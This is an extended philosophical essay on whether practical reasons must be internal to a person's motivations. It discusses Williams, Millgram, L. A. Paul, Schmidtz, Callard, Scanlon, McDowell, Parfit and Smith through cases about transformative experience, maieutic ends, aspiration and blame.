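In 1996 Millgram used his view of experience to argue against Williams. According to Finlay, he suggested that a person may need certain experiences before they can respond to some of their reasons. Michelle may be an example. If reviving trees was already worth her while before she tried it, then she had a reason to do it for its own sake. But perhaps nothing she wanted at the time could have led her to see this, however well she deliberated. If so, she had an external reason, and she needed the experience of trying to revive a dying tree in her job to recognise it.

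Finlay also quotes Millgram's claim that instrumentalism, the view that people reason only about means to their ends, is "the extra ingredient" that makes internalism reasonable. If all practical reasoning served existing desires, it would make sense to tie a person's reasons to the conclusions such reasoning could reach. But Michelle reasoned from her enjoyment to an end that served none of her earlier desires. Millgram therefore thinks internalism loses its main support if pleasure can give people new ends this way.

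Williams can reply well to the second argument because he allows deliberation to do more than find means. After the tree recovers, Michelle's delight is part of what moves her, and generalising from it could be a sound deliberative route. An internalist can therefore accept everything Millgram says about how she reasoned once she had enjoyed the work.

It is harder to say what reasons Michelle had before she tried reviving a tree. An internalist can add to her deliberation the fact that she would find it thrilling, and since most people would want to try something on learning this, she probably had an internal reason to *try* it. It doesn't follow that she had an internal reason to care about trees for their own sake. To show that, an internalist would have to say that a vivid enough imagination could have given her the same delight in advance. Perhaps it could have, since she already worked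 with plants and knew what a healthy tree looked like. If it couldn't, the internalist should say that her reason to care for trees began when she enjoyed doing so, and that Millgram is wrong to date it earlier. Michelle's pleasure is evidence that tending trees is worth her while now, but both sides accept that, so it doesn't settle which of them is right.

Millgram's other objection, as Robertson describes it, concerns reasons that disappear once a person knows the relevant facts, as Nate's does when someone tells him about the surprise party. For example, a man may be too insensitive to appreciate what closer friendships would be like. He has a reason to become more sensitive, but if he could fully appreciate what he was missing, he would already be sensitive and wouldn't need to change. Robertson's reply about Nate seems to work here too. The man can act on his reason under another description,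 perhaps because his sister tells him that his life would go better if he listened more.

### Experiences that cannot be assessed in advance

Michelle's thrill was unexpected, but someone could have told her enough about it to make her curious. However, the American philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences are *epistemically transformative*, meaning that a person can find out what they are like only by having them, as with the taste of a fruit unlike any they have eaten. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes what a person fundamentally cares about. Paul focuses mainly on experiences that are both, and her main real example is having a first child. She also imagines a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say that they love it, but that you can't understand what it is like while you are human.

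Paul criticizes a natural way of making large decisions, in which you imagine each outcome, ask how good it would be for you, and choose the option with the highest expected value. You calculate an option's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. People are used to not knowing the probabilities, but Paul argues that with transformative experiences they don't know the *values* either, because these depend on what the outcome would be like. The calculation also doesn't settle whether a person's present or future preferences should count. Someone who now enjoys quiet evenings may stop caring about them after having a child.

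Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to have a child. To test whether she has an internal reason to do so, we have to supply the relevant facts she doesn't know, and what it would be like to love this child seems highly relevant. If Paul is right, nobody can supply it. If we leave it out, Nadia is still deliberating in ignorance of something relevant. If we ask what she would want after the experience, we are asking about a woman whose S has changed, but the deliberative route was supposed to start from Nadia's current S. The advice model doesn't avoid this problem. An adviser who had somehow lived both lives would have acquired two sets of values, and would need some further reason to advise Nadia from one of them.

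Nadia can still deliberate soundly about much of her decision. She knows roughly what children cost and how poorly their parents sleep, and she may want her own mother to have a grandchild. These facts can give her pro tanto reasons for or against having a child, and none of them requires her to know what it is like to be a parent. But she can't deliberate her way to any reason that depends on the value of parenthood itself. Daniel is in a similar position if combat is transformative. He can imagine a wet field fairly accurately, but if nobody can know in advance what it is like to be under fire, his picture of the army lacks something he can't add.

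Many people think Paul exaggerates the difficulty. Nadia can ask parents who are like her, or look at how satisfied such people say they are, and use this to estimate the value of having a child. Millgram also accepts testimony in place of experience. Paul replies that someone who relies on such reports instead of her own sense of what her life would be like is making one of her most personal choices as if it were somebody else's. That may be uncomfortable, but it doesn't make the reports bad evidence. If Nadia cares about being satisfied later, they could give her an internal reason to have a child. But she would be acting on other people's word that parenthood is worthwhile, before she can appreciate for herself what makes it so.

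Once her daughter is born, Nadia loves her and can deliberate soundly from that love to getting up at three in the morning. She may say that she had these reasons to become a parent all along. But her gladness is weak evidence for this, because having the child may have produced the values by which she now judges her choice. Her sister, who decided against children, may be equally glad of her own choice, and the vampires in the thought experiment are also glad of theirs.

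This seems to threaten Millgram's view that pleasure is evidence of what is worth wanting, but the order of events matters. Michelle enjoyed reviving the tree before she had any general wish to revive things, so that wish can't have caused her enjoyment. Nadia's delight and love may have arrived together, which makes it harder to treat the delight as independent evidence. Many cases lie in between. *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* notes that wine can become far more pleasant with repeated tasting, and that what people enjoy depends largely on how their tastes have developed. Someone who has learned to love wine may have become able to notice what was good in it, or may only have come to like it. One sign that he notices more is that he can now tell apart wines that used to taste the same to him.

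Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. Nadia may have this curiosity now, so it could give her an internal reason to have a child. But the same curiosity could also give her a reason to emigrate or take holy orders, and it is not yet a reason to value what parents value. Agnes Callard's work on aspiration concerns people who want more than to satisfy their curiosity and try to acquire values they can so far only partly appreciate.

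## New ends that are chosen or grown into

Michelle didn't set out to love reviving trees, but people also try to acquire ends on purpose. Someone leaving school with no idea what to do may badly want to find something. Someone bored by classical music may take a class in the hope of coming to love it. Both have a motive to acquire a new end before they have it, so internalists can easily say they have a reason to try. It is harder to say whether that motive also gives them a reason to value the end they acquire.

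### Kate, who wants to settle on a career

Schmidtz describes a teenager, Kate, who wants to do something with her life but does not know what. She concludes that medical school would give her the career she is looking for, and becomes a surgeon. By then she pursues surgery for its own sake. Her teenage goal of settling on a career was what Schmidtz calls a maieutic end, an end that a person achieves by coming to have other ends. "Maieutic" refers to midwifery.

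The man who chose a two-mile run for exercise still had to run it, but Kate achieves her goal of settling on a career just by choosing surgery. She is no longer pursuing that goal when she operates on a patient ten years later, whereas Helen still wanted a good life after she decided to teach.

Schmidtz argues that a person's reasons for *choosing* an end can differ from their reasons for *pursuing* it. Surgery can therefore be a final end for Kate, something she pursues for its own sake, even if she chose it in order to have a career. Schmidtz uses himself as an example. He loves to write, and becoming devoted to writing may have got him a job at a research university. He may even have known, when he began to cultivate the taste, that good things happen to people who love to write. If his reasons for pursuing writing had to be the same as his reasons for taking it up, he could not still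 want to write after he retired.

A person can also choose an end because of how they expect to feel about it later. A student might be ambivalent about every possible major and choose philosophy because she expects to come to see it as good in itself.

### Whether the old end is still the real one

Surgery can remain one of Kate's ends after the wish that led her to it, to settle on a career, has gone. That wish goes away because she has fulfilled it, and it comes back only if she tires of surgery and longs for something new. If she had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige.

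Schmidtz agrees with a possible objection that Kate still values having a career, but he distinguishes between what people value and what they pursue. If you park on a hill and the brake fails, you will run after your car. Once you have secured it, you stop running, though you value the car as much as before. Likewise, Kate has no need to pursue a career in general, because she already has one. This distinction doesn't show that she pursues surgery for its own sake, and Schmidtz admits that some people settle on a career and then pursue it for the money or to keep busy. He claims only that others come to care about the work itself.

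He finds a broader maieutic end, that of finding something to live for, harder to deal with. He thinks people look for careers, spouses and ideals because they have this end, and nobody finishes pursuing it in the way that Kate finishes choosing a career. So perhaps she operates on people only because it gives her something to live for.

He replies with a story about Kate, whose husband dies in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him only in order to have someone to live for, her devotion should end when he dies, and she should start looking for a replacement. She used to say that there were lots of fish in the sea. Now she can't see it that way, although she needs someone to live for as much as she ever did. So she must have been devoted to her husband in particular.

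The story is convincing about marriage, but some people treat their careers differently. If Kate's hands began to shake and she moved cheerfully into hospital management, we might suspect that she had mainly wanted something absorbing to do. If she instead missed operating for years, however busy she was, surgery had become a final end for her.

### Whether the benefit of an end is a reason to value it

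Suppose a rich aunt promises Kate a house if she comes to love opera. Kate now has a good reason to buy some recordings and try. But philosophers call the promise the wrong kind of reason for loving opera, because it counts in favour of the attitude without showing that opera deserves it. One could raise the same objection about Kate's career. Having surgery as an end gives her something to live for, but that benefit doesn't make surgery worth valuing.

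Schmidtz answers a closely related objection, which he credits to Scott MacDonald, though he does not discuss this one by name. The related objection is that choosing something as a final end may mean taking it to be good in itself. Kate's reason for choosing surgery would then have to be the same as her reason for pursuing it, namely that it is good in itself. Schmidtz replies that the meaning of the words does not guarantee this, since we can easily conceive of a difference between what drives him to write and what drove him to nurture that drive.

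He is right that the two can differ, but they also differ in the case of the aunt, and that difference makes her promise the wrong kind of reason. His position is easier to defend when he limits it to the claim that final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se". He can then agree that Kate's need for a career is no reason to value surgery.

Kate's need is also better connected to surgery than the aunt's house is to opera. On his view, an end gives a person something to live for only to the extent that pursuing it makes them feel they are doing something important. Knowing that her patients depend on her can make Kate feel this. But it would hardly do so if she thought their recovery didn't matter, and if their recovery does matter, that is a reason to value surgery itself. So Kate may benefit from having the end only because she sees reasons of the right kind for it.

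This answer is incomplete, because people can feel that something is important when it isn't. Schmidtz mentions a chess grand master who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing his capacity to find anything else important. We can criticise his choice if he has less to live for than he could have had, but that criticism is about what chess has done to him and doesn't settle how much chess is worth.

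### Where the chain of reasons stops

Kate chose surgery because she wanted a career, and she wanted a career because she wanted something to live for. She never chose to want something to live for, so it may seem that Schmidtz has only moved the unchosen end back a step.

He accepts that people have many ends they never chose, and thinks they need some of these to choose others. Most people find that they want to survive and to be good at what they do. They need no reason to have these ends but would need one to reject them, so the ends are stable enough to help people judge new ones. Kate enjoys playing jazz guitar, but her friends call her playing intolerable. Because she wants to be competent, their opinion counts against making music her career and in favour of medicine, which suits her talents. She also wants work that is hard enough to keep her interested, just as people who build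 model ships would lose interest if a ship took only a moment to assemble.

Several careers may still rank equally. If so, he says, Kate should pick one when the drawbacks of waiting become too great, and hope to grow into it. He points out that people choose means the same way, as when they buy a car and none on the market is clearly best. But this supports picking some career more than it supports picking surgery in particular.

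Schmidtz also tries to show that no end has to remain without a justification. He gives three versions of his account. In the first, people simply want something to live for. In the second, this want is justified because having something to live for makes people more likely to survive, and survival is the end they start with. In the third, survival is justified too, because people have to be alive to pursue the ends they have found. A child who instinctively wants to live may grow up to want to live so that she can care for her patients. He compares the instinct to a launching pad, which is no longer needed after the rocket takes off.

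The third version is circular, since Kate's ends help to keep her alive and being alive lets her pursue her ends. He argues that the circle is not vicious, because its links are factual claims about human psychology and because people complete it gradually. No end in it lacks a rationale. But a man who lived for counting blades of grass could complete a similar circle, since counting would give him something to live for and so help keep him alive to count. If he found the work demanding and important, it is hard to see what in the circle would weigh against him. The circle shows that a person's ends can support one another, but not that they are worth having.

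Schmidtz's argument does not show that deliberation can begin without a motive. He grants that it does not apply to people with no desire to live, unless some other desire, such as a desire to avoid boredom, can take its place. So he can agree with Williams that deliberation has to start from something in the motivational set (S). But he rejects the stronger Humean claim that a new desire must get its content from an old one. For example, a wish to settle on a career can lead someone to want to be a surgeon, even though the original wish was not about surgery.

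### Whether surgery is a new final end for Kate

In this version of the story, surgery passes the first part of the test for a new final end, because the teenage Kate had no idea what she wanted to do. It seems to pass the second part too, because she still wants to operate even though she has achieved, and so no longer has, the end that led her to surgery. In fairness to the Humean, we should also ask whether she wants to operate only because she wants something to live for. Suppose that at sixty she has grandchildren, a garden and more than enough to live for. If she would still mind giving up surgery, it passes the second part. It also passes the third. Her wish for a career didn't favour surgery over becoming an astronaut, and it doesn't help her decide whether to spend a free afternoon practising a difficult stitch or catching up on her notes, but her love of surgery may.

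It is less clear that Kate reached this end by deliberating. Her deliberation led her to medical school, but deciding to do something doesn't make anyone love it. Schmidtz says people often grow into an end step by step, partly through habit, as they do when they come to love a person. So reasoning may have given Kate an aim that became a final end through years of practice.

If Kate could have taken a pill to make her love surgery, she might have reasoned soundly that taking it would settle the question of her career. But her love would no more be a conclusion of her reasoning than a headache from the pill would be. Growing into surgery is different if her devotion responds to what surgery is like, so that she would have left if she had found that operations seldom helped anyone. However, Schmidtz also mentions the drive to resolve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes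 that clash. A woman who has spent ten years training as a surgeon does not want to think that surgery is a waste of time. If that is why Kate loves it, she would have come to love law just as much if she had trained in it, and her love is poor evidence that surgery is worthwhile.

### The student who cannot yet love music

In *Aspiration* (2018), the American philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word "aspiring" only for people who are trying to value one particular thing. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson 2024) notes that she doesn't count going to medical school to get a stable career, because such a student already understands their goal, even if they acquire new values on the way. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard also excludes young people who go to Europe to find themselves, unless they are looking for something more specific. On this account, Kate was not aspiring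 at eighteen, when she didn't much mind which career she ended up with. She may have begun to later, since Callard says that people who think they know what they will get out of a career sometimes discover how much they have to learn about it.

Callard's main example is a class in music appreciation. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls two of the students Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get it without understanding music. Jane wants one too, but she would refuse any way of getting it that didn't also help her appreciate music. She doesn't yet appreciate it, and gets through symphonies by promising herself chocolate or imagining herself walking into a concert hall as a music lover. She can't say, to her own satisfaction, what she expects to get out of the class.

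If Jane says she is listening to a symphony because music is worth hearing for its own sake, she claims a greater love of music than she has. If she says she wants a good grade, she sounds like Brad. Callard thinks Jane can't just give both reasons, because that would describe someone who already loved music and was, oddly, taking a class in how to appreciate it. Callard concludes that Jane has a single reason with two "faces", which she calls a *proleptic* reason, meaning one that anticipates something still to come. The proximate face is something that appeals to Jane now, such as the grade. The distal face is the value of music as Jane will see it if she succeeds. Jane acts on the proximate face as a stand-in for the distal one, and knows that it is only a stand-in.

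Callard argues that neither Jane's current desires nor her later love of music can explain what she is doing. A slight desire to hear music would explain why she puts on a record, but not why she works at wanting music *more*. Callard imagines Sue and Anne, who enjoy music equally. Sue is satisfied with this and Anne is not, and only Anne has a reason to take the class, so her reason can't come from the enjoyment they share. A full love of music would explain Jane's listening, but she doesn't have it yet, and Callard thinks she can't reach it through imagination. In a passage that Wolfson quotes, Callard says that even Williams's generous view of deliberation cannot give people imaginations that "so far outstrip" what currently moves them. Callard (2016) therefore concludes in *Proleptic Reasons* that these reasons are not internal, because learning to value something in a new way is not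 a matter of satisfying the values one already has.

She does think an old desire has to point the aspirant in roughly the right direction. As she tells Marshall, Socrates was interested in the young Alcibiades because Alcibiades wanted to rule the world. Socrates hoped to show him that what he really wanted was wisdom, which would be a fuller expression of his ambition and not a means of satisfying it. She may concede too much with this example, because a Humean will say that if Alcibiades really wanted wisdom, he had that end all along.

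### The internalist's answer

Unlike Sue, Anne is dissatisfied with how little she enjoys music. As Wolfson points out, her dissatisfaction can move her to act, so it belongs in her S. It may come from curiosity, or from a feeling that she is at fault for not enjoying music more. She might say that other people seem to get more out of music than she does and that she would like to know what it is. She already fully understands this reason. If she wants to come to value music and the class is a good way to do so, she has an internal reason to take it.

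Callard tells Marshall that this dissatisfaction is "not just another desire" but an attempt to acquire one. She compares an aspirant to an arrow in flight. We can't describe Jane's progress just by listing what she wants at each moment, any more than we can describe the arrow's motion just by listing the places it occupies. But people can have desires about where they are going. A traveller who is still in Florence may already want to be in Rome.

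thiagovscoelho's *Aspiration summary* (2023), a blogger's chapter-by-chapter guide to the book, reports a better reply. If Jane wants to desire music only to get a good grade or seem cultured, her wish is too limited to sustain years of effort. If she wants to desire music for its own sake, she wants something whose value she doesn't yet fully understand, so her wish is itself proleptic. This seems a fair description of Jane's wish, but the wish is still in her S. Daniel didn't fully understand what he wanted when he wanted to join the army, and that was no reason to deny that he wanted it.

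Katsafanas doubts that aspiration requires a special kind of reason. He once detested running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge, so he tried to make himself enjoy it. Running got easier, and he began to notice things he hadn't expected to like, such as his control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. He grants that his mild desire to run could not by itself explain why he worked to deepen it, but he sees no need to explain months of effort by a single desire. He adds that ordinary reasons often combine in ways other than simple addition. An athlete who wants both a challenge and a win won't be satisfied by tying his shoes together to get the challenge or by playing against children to get the win. He also points out that people constantly act on goals they can't describe well.

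These objections make it hard to believe that Jane needs a new kind of reason to take the class, but they also make it less obvious that her end is new. Wolfson explains why she takes the class by appealing to her partial grasp of the value of music, and he complains that Callard mentions this grasp but then argues as if Jane had none. But if Jane already values music a little for its own sake, she may only be strengthening an old end, and she would then fail the first part of the test. She passes more clearly if she starts out merely curious, because a person can be curious about music without loving it. For example, someone might find out what others hear in Mahler and be content never to hear him again.

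Jane passes the second part if she keeps listening after the class is over and her friends have lost interest in music. By then she will have fulfilled her wish to come to love music, so that wish will be gone, as Kate's wish to settle on a career was. Jane easily passes the third part, because she will now care which of two recordings of a symphony she hears, even if both are equally useful for her exam.

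### What the earlier motive justifies

Suppose someone offered Jane a pill that would make her love every piece on the syllabus. If all she wanted was to love music, she should take it and skip the class. But she might refuse, because she wants to hear what is good in the music, and for all she knows the pill would work equally well on bad music. Her wish to love music gives her a reason to take the class and find out whether the music deserves her love, but the wish isn't evidence that it does, since she could have the same wish even if it didn't.

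So Jane's earlier motive, like Kate's, justifies only the process of acquiring the new end. Schmidtz accepts this about Kate, and even says that an end that simply grips her is rational in a sense, so long as the process of adopting it served an end she had at the time. On his account, someone could rationally choose a worthless end. For Callard, the value Jane is learning to appreciate is what ultimately justifies her effort. Callard tells Marshall that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiring is a way of learning about value and "you cannot learn what is not the case". If so, a student who works equally hard to love something worthless has no proleptic reason to do so, however similar the two efforts feel.

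An internalist can say instead that Jane's reasons change as she learns. When she enrols, she has a reason to take the class. Once she can hear how a theme from the first movement returns in the last, she has a reason to love the symphony. If Callard is right that Jane couldn't have imagined this beforehand, she spent months working towards a love she did not yet have a reason to feel. Similarly, a person can have a reason to learn Greek before they have any reason to prefer one reading of a Greek poem to another.

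Even if Callard is right that proleptic reasons are not internal, they apply only to people who are already trying to change. She says that Sue, who is content with her slight enjoyment of music, has no reason to take the class, although music is as valuable as ever. Her account would therefore help Owen Wingrave's family only if Owen were already trying to care about the army.

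## How to judge a claim that someone has a reason they cannot reach

Owen Wingrave isn't trying to care about the army, and no reasoning from what he does care about would lead him to enlist. His family still say he has a reason to enlist. People often talk this way about someone they can't persuade, and they don't always mean that the person has an external reason. Four questions help show what a speaker means and whether it could be true.

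1. Does the speaker hope that the person would reach the reason by deliberating after all?
2. Does the speaker mean only that things would be better if the person acted?
3. Is the speaker accusing the person of irrationality, or of something else, such as cruelty or selfishness?
4. If the speaker still means that the person has an external reason, what would make that true?

Few readers will share the Wingraves' view of family honour, so it is fairer to externalists to ask these questions about a case where most people will side with the speaker.

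### The husband who does not care

In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, Williams imagines a man who treats his wife badly. A friend tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, but he says he doesn't care. The friend tries everything he can think of, but nothing in the husband's motivational set (S) would lead him, by sound deliberation, to treat her better. Williams concludes that the husband has no reason to do so. Brunero finds this counterintuitive enough to make us ask why we should believe internalism at all.

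Few real husbands are like this. A husband who says he doesn't care may still dread living alone, or want his daughter to keep visiting. Either motive would probably give him an internal reason to behave better, though a rather self-interested one. The case tests internalism only if we suppose he has no such motives. We would seldom know this about anyone, as with the patient who refuses his medicine.

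### Speaking in hope, and blaming

The friend doesn't know it either when he first speaks. He may be guessing that the husband cares more than he admits, and that a reminder of what his wife has put up with would bring this out. If so, he is claiming that the husband has an internal reason, and he is mistaken if the guess is wrong.

Making his claim might also help make it true. Queloz describes Williams's suggestion, which Miranda Fricker has developed, that people sometimes say "you have a reason" before it is true, hoping to make it true. If the husband wants his friend's respect, hearing what the friend expects of him may give him a motive he lacked. Williams calls this a proleptic mechanism. The speaker anticipates a reason the other person doesn't have yet, whereas Callard's music student already acts on her proleptic reason.

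Williams explains blame in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a simple argument from blame to external reasons, which he needs to answer. If people do wrong, we can rightly blame them, and blaming them implies that they had a reason to act otherwise. But some acts are wrong whatever the person who does them wants, so people must have some reasons that don't depend on what they want. Williams accepts that blame implies a reason, but he answers that most people have something like a disposition to want the respect of others, so by blaming them, or being ready to, we give them a reason to behave better.

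This works for a man who already wanted his friends' respect. He had an internal reason not to insult his wife, whether or not he thought of it, because he would lose that respect if he did. But if he starts to want their respect only once they blame him, their blame gives him a reason to behave better in future without showing that he had one when he insulted her. In both cases his reason concerns his standing with his friends, whereas they presumably meant that his wife's unhappiness was a reason. Williams could reply that people often come to care about what others expect them to care about. Many philosophers would still object, as the encyclopedia notes, that blame is appropriate when someone deserves it and not merely when it would influence them.

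If the husband wants nobody's respect, blame can't give him a reason. Williams distinguishes blame that hopes to make a person recognise something from blame that only rejects what the person did, and only the second kind suits this husband. An internalist might do better to deny that blaming someone implies they had a reason to act differently. The encyclopedia mentions a weaker condition, which it credits to Nomy Arpaly: an act is blameworthy if it comes from a character that lacks certain concerns. We could then blame the husband but not a tiger or a falling tree. This condition also seems closer to what people resent in him, which is that he doesn't care.

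Blame is also the basis of an argument for internalism. Russ Shafer-Landau reads Williams as holding that it is fair to blame people only if they could have acted otherwise, and that people's desires and dispositions limit what they can do. An externalist will reply that if the husband is polite to waiters, he could speak to his wife in the same way, and that not wanting to is different from being unable to.

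### Better, cruel or irrational

Suppose the friend gives up hope of persuading the husband. The friend can still say that it would be better if the husband were nicer to his wife. Williams agrees, and an internalist can say this without claiming anything about the husband's reasons. In the same way, we can say that it would be better if the rain held off for her birthday without thinking that the rain has a reason to hold off.

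The friend may also want to criticise the husband, and Williams lets the friend call him ungrateful, inconsiderate, selfish, sexist and brutal. In 1979 Williams thought that externalists also wanted to call such a man irrational. He suspected them of bluff, because a man can reason perfectly well from what he cares about and still treat his wife badly. Williams later withdrew this complaint. But without the charge of irrationality, it is less clear what externalists add by saying that the husband has a reason to treat her better, once everyone has agreed that he is cruel and selfish.

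The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replied, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), that these criticisms already imply that the husband has a reason to stop. To call him cruel is to say that his wife's suffering fails to move him as it should. If her suffering were no reason for him to stop, it is hard to see why being unmoved by it would be a fault. In his 2001 postscript, Williams agreed that it is a fault, and that the husband can't escape the criticism by pointing out that he lacks the relevant motives. But he denied that the things the husband ignores are therefore already his reasons, and held that the husband is at fault because they are not.

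Scanlon also argues from how people think about their own reasons. If the friend judges that his own wife's unhappiness is a reason for him to change, he is committed to thinking that the same consideration would be a reason for anyone in relevantly similar circumstances. He can't exempt the husband just because the husband is someone else. An internalist can accept this and say that what a person cares about is one of the relevant circumstances. For example, the dancing at the party is a reason to go for Ronnie and anyone else who loves to dance, but not for Bradley, who doesn't.

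The friend therefore has to ask whether his concern for his wife is like Ronnie's love of dancing. Ronnie would agree that if he stopped enjoying dancing, he would have no reason to go. The friend probably wouldn't agree that if he stopped caring about his wife, her unhappiness would give him no reason to do anything. He would think he had become blind to something important. So he doesn't treat his caring as a condition of having the reason. This doesn't prove him right, since he makes the judgement as someone who does care, but internalists need to explain why he thinks this way.

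### Making sense of people

Scanlon and many others take internalism to be a rule about what people should count as a reason when they deliberate. Queloz argues that this reading conflicts with Williams's later work. A generous man thinks about what other people need. If he acts instead because he likes to think of himself as generous, he is guilty of what Williams calls moral self-indulgence, and a rule requiring people to consult their own motives would encourage that.

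On Queloz's reading, internalism belongs to what Williams called the ethnographic stance. An anthropologist living among strangers can learn to think like them and work out what they have reason to do, without making their reasons her own. People can also take this stance toward themselves. While deliberating, the friend rightly treats his wife's unhappiness as a reason independent of his own desires. If he steps back and asks why it counts with him but not with other people, his dispositions explain why.

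Someone who accepted this answer might start to care less after learning that his reasons depend on dispositions he could easily have lacked. Queloz thinks Williams came to take this worry seriously and spent much of his later work on it. Williams's last book, *Truth and Truthfulness*, explains how valuing truth for its own sake helps people get other things they want. Learning this can strengthen a person's confidence in being truthful, because the person already has other reasons to care about truth and the explanation doesn't replace them.

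Queloz also thinks internalism affects how we should treat people who disagree with us about their own reasons. If they are ignorant or confused, we can correct them, as we would correct a child who has misunderstood the rules of a game. If they have different motives that we can make sense of, we should speak to them as equals, even when we disagree strongly. This view is attractive for disagreements about religion or politics, but less comfortable to apply to the husband, because the friend can easily make sense of his behaviour.

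Queloz's reading also makes it harder to say whether the friend's claim is true. He holds that the truth of a claim about reasons depends on people's motives when it is made from the ethnographic stance, but not when it is made while deliberating. The friend, however, is talking about somebody else. If he speaks as an adviser who takes the words "If I were you" seriously, he will find that the husband has no reason to change. If he speaks from his own view of what matters, Scanlon's argument applies and he will say that there is a reason. Unless something determines which stance he should take, an externalist can accept most of what Queloz says and still insist that the claim is true.

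### Coming to see a matter rightly

Williams argued that an external reason could move the husband only if he came to believe in it by deliberating correctly, and that he has no motive to start from. John McDowell answered in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995) that the husband need not come to believe in it by deliberating. A well-brought-up child learns to notice when someone is hurt and to see this as a reason to stop. Nobody argues the child into it from desires it already had. An adult who missed this upbringing might come to see things the same way through a conversion. If he then sees them rightly, he already had the reason before the conversion, when no reasoning could have led him to it.

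Wang Huaping (王华平), in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External reasons and ethical life"), defends this answer by explaining how conversion differs from deliberation. Deliberation is an activity of the whole person. But someone looking at a drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit may suddenly see the rabbit without deliberating. A shift in attention changes how the visual system processes the lines, and the person is aware only of the result. Wang thinks conversion happens in a similar way. Perhaps the husband hears his daughter imitating him one evening, and his jokes about his wife no longer sound like jokes to him.

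Wang argues that a belief acquired in this way can be justified even if the person can't give an argument for it, just as someone who sees a red triangle is entitled to believe it is there without being able to argue for it. He adds that a convert to a religion lacks this kind of basis in experience.

McDowell's comparison with the drawing is unfortunate, because neither way of seeing the drawing is the right one. A man brought up to despise women may hear his wife's complaints as nagging just as immediately as the convert hears the cruelty in his own jokes. To say which man hears correctly, McDowell needs an account of good upbringing, and he can't define it merely as the kind that teaches people to see the reasons there are. Brunero reads McDowell slightly differently, as holding that nobody deliberates well without the motives of a virtuous person. He observes that McDowell's position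 then depends entirely on defending such a demanding standard of deliberation.

Wang also says that a good upbringing gives people the ability to see reasons, that something such as a fixed belief can block this ability, and that conversion releases it. Internalists can welcome this, because if the husband has the ability, he is disposed to be moved by his wife's unhappiness. He may then have an internal reason, if an accurate description of her unhappiness would bring out that disposition. A husband who never had the upbringing is a harder case for internalists, because he has no such ability to release.

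Williams replies to McDowell, as we saw earlier, that what a fully virtuous person would do may not suit the person in question. A moderate drinker can safely keep wine in the house, but someone who can't stop at one glass has a good reason not to. Similarly, a kind husband might try to make up for a bad year by taking his wife away for a fortnight, but this husband, given his temper, might do her more good by moving out. An externalist can answer with the advice model, as in the case of the angry squash player, and ask what a virtuous adviser who knew the husband would want him to do.

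Williams also demands that a claim about the husband's reasons be specifically about him. Dean Lubin, whom Wang discusses, thinks McDowell can't meet this demand, because on McDowell's account the claim is only about what someone who deliberated correctly would do. Wang replies that the husband's new belief comes from something like perception, not deliberation. That explains how he could come to believe the claim, but Lubin's objection is to its content. A better reply is that the claim is about the husband because he is the one hurting his wife. If Williams also wants it to concern what the husband *cares about*, he is asking externalists to accept internalism.

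### Agony

Derek Parfit thinks externalists don't need to explain in other terms what makes a claim about reasons true. In *On What Matters* (2011), he says that nobody can helpfully define what a reason is, and that we grasp the idea by thinking thoughts that use it. One of his examples of such a thought is that everyone always has a reason to want not to be in agony. He calls himself an objectivist because he thinks such reasons come from what agony is like. He calls his opponents, who include internalists such as Williams, subjectivists.

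Parfit argues against subjectivists without relying on morality. Suppose a man learns that an abscess will put him in agony next month unless a dentist treats it today. He pictures the pain vividly and makes no mistake about the probabilities, but still has no desire to avoid it. According to subjectivists, his reasons depend on what he would want after deliberating this carefully. They must therefore say that he has no reason to avoid the agony, but Parfit thinks he plainly does.

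Subjectivists might answer that any fully rational person would want to avoid future agony. Parfit says that only objectivists are entitled to this answer. Objectivists can say that being fully rational includes having certain desires, such as this one, because we have decisive reasons to have them. Subjectivists ask only that people follow the right procedures when they deliberate, and someone can do that and still care about almost anything. Parfit gives the example of an imaginary man who doesn't mind what he will suffer on future Tuesdays.

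In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith disputes both the claim that reasons are indefinable and the argument about agony. He thinks we can probably define a reason for believing something as evidence that it is true. If we could define reasons for belief but not reasons for desire, the word "reason" would cover unrelated things, like a word that meant "a number or a dog". Smith therefore follows Judith Jarvis Thomson, who holds that a reason for an attitude is evidence that the attitude is correct. It is correct to admire what is admirable and to desire what is desirable. For Smith, something is desirable if we would desire it when fully informed and rational.

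Smith says that Parfit, in his argument about agony, overlooks the difference between the claims subjectivists start from and those they can derive. Smith starts from the claim that a fully rational person has two abilities, to believe things for reasons and to satisfy desires, and uses both without conflict. The two sometimes conflict, as when someone who badly wants to be well convinces himself that he is. Smith argues that a person can avoid such conflict only if he strongly wants not to interfere with either ability, in himself or anyone else, and wants to help everyone to have them. Agony undermines both abilities, so any fully rational person would want to avoid it, and everyone has a reason to.

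If this argument succeeded, it would also help the friend, since years of bullying can leave a woman unable to think clearly or pursue what she wants. But Smith only sketches it, and the step from a person's own abilities to other people's looks weak. The husband could keep his own thinking free of wishful beliefs without caring whether his wife could do the same. The argument also seems to miss what is bad about agony. If a drug let the man with the abscess think and act normally while he suffered, he would surely still have a reason to want the pain to stop. Smith suggests that pain counts as agony only if it undermines these abilities, but the man's reason to want it to stop doesn't seem to depend on whether we call it agony.

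An internalist who rejects Smith's derivation has to say that the man has no reason to see the dentist today. Williams would stress that this conclusion assumes a lot, since the man will desperately want the pain to stop next month, and most people who vividly imagine this find that they care now. If he still doesn't care, internalists can call him imprudent and say that he will have a reason later. Most of Parfit's readers will feel that he already has one, and this intuition is at least as strong as any about the husband.

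### The comparison with reasons for belief

We saw with the film whose ending a friend gives away that people can have reasons to believe things regardless of what they want. Likewise, a note from the wife saying that she has left for good would give the husband a reason to believe it. Externalists argue that if there are such reasons for belief, it is arbitrary to deny that there can be any for action.

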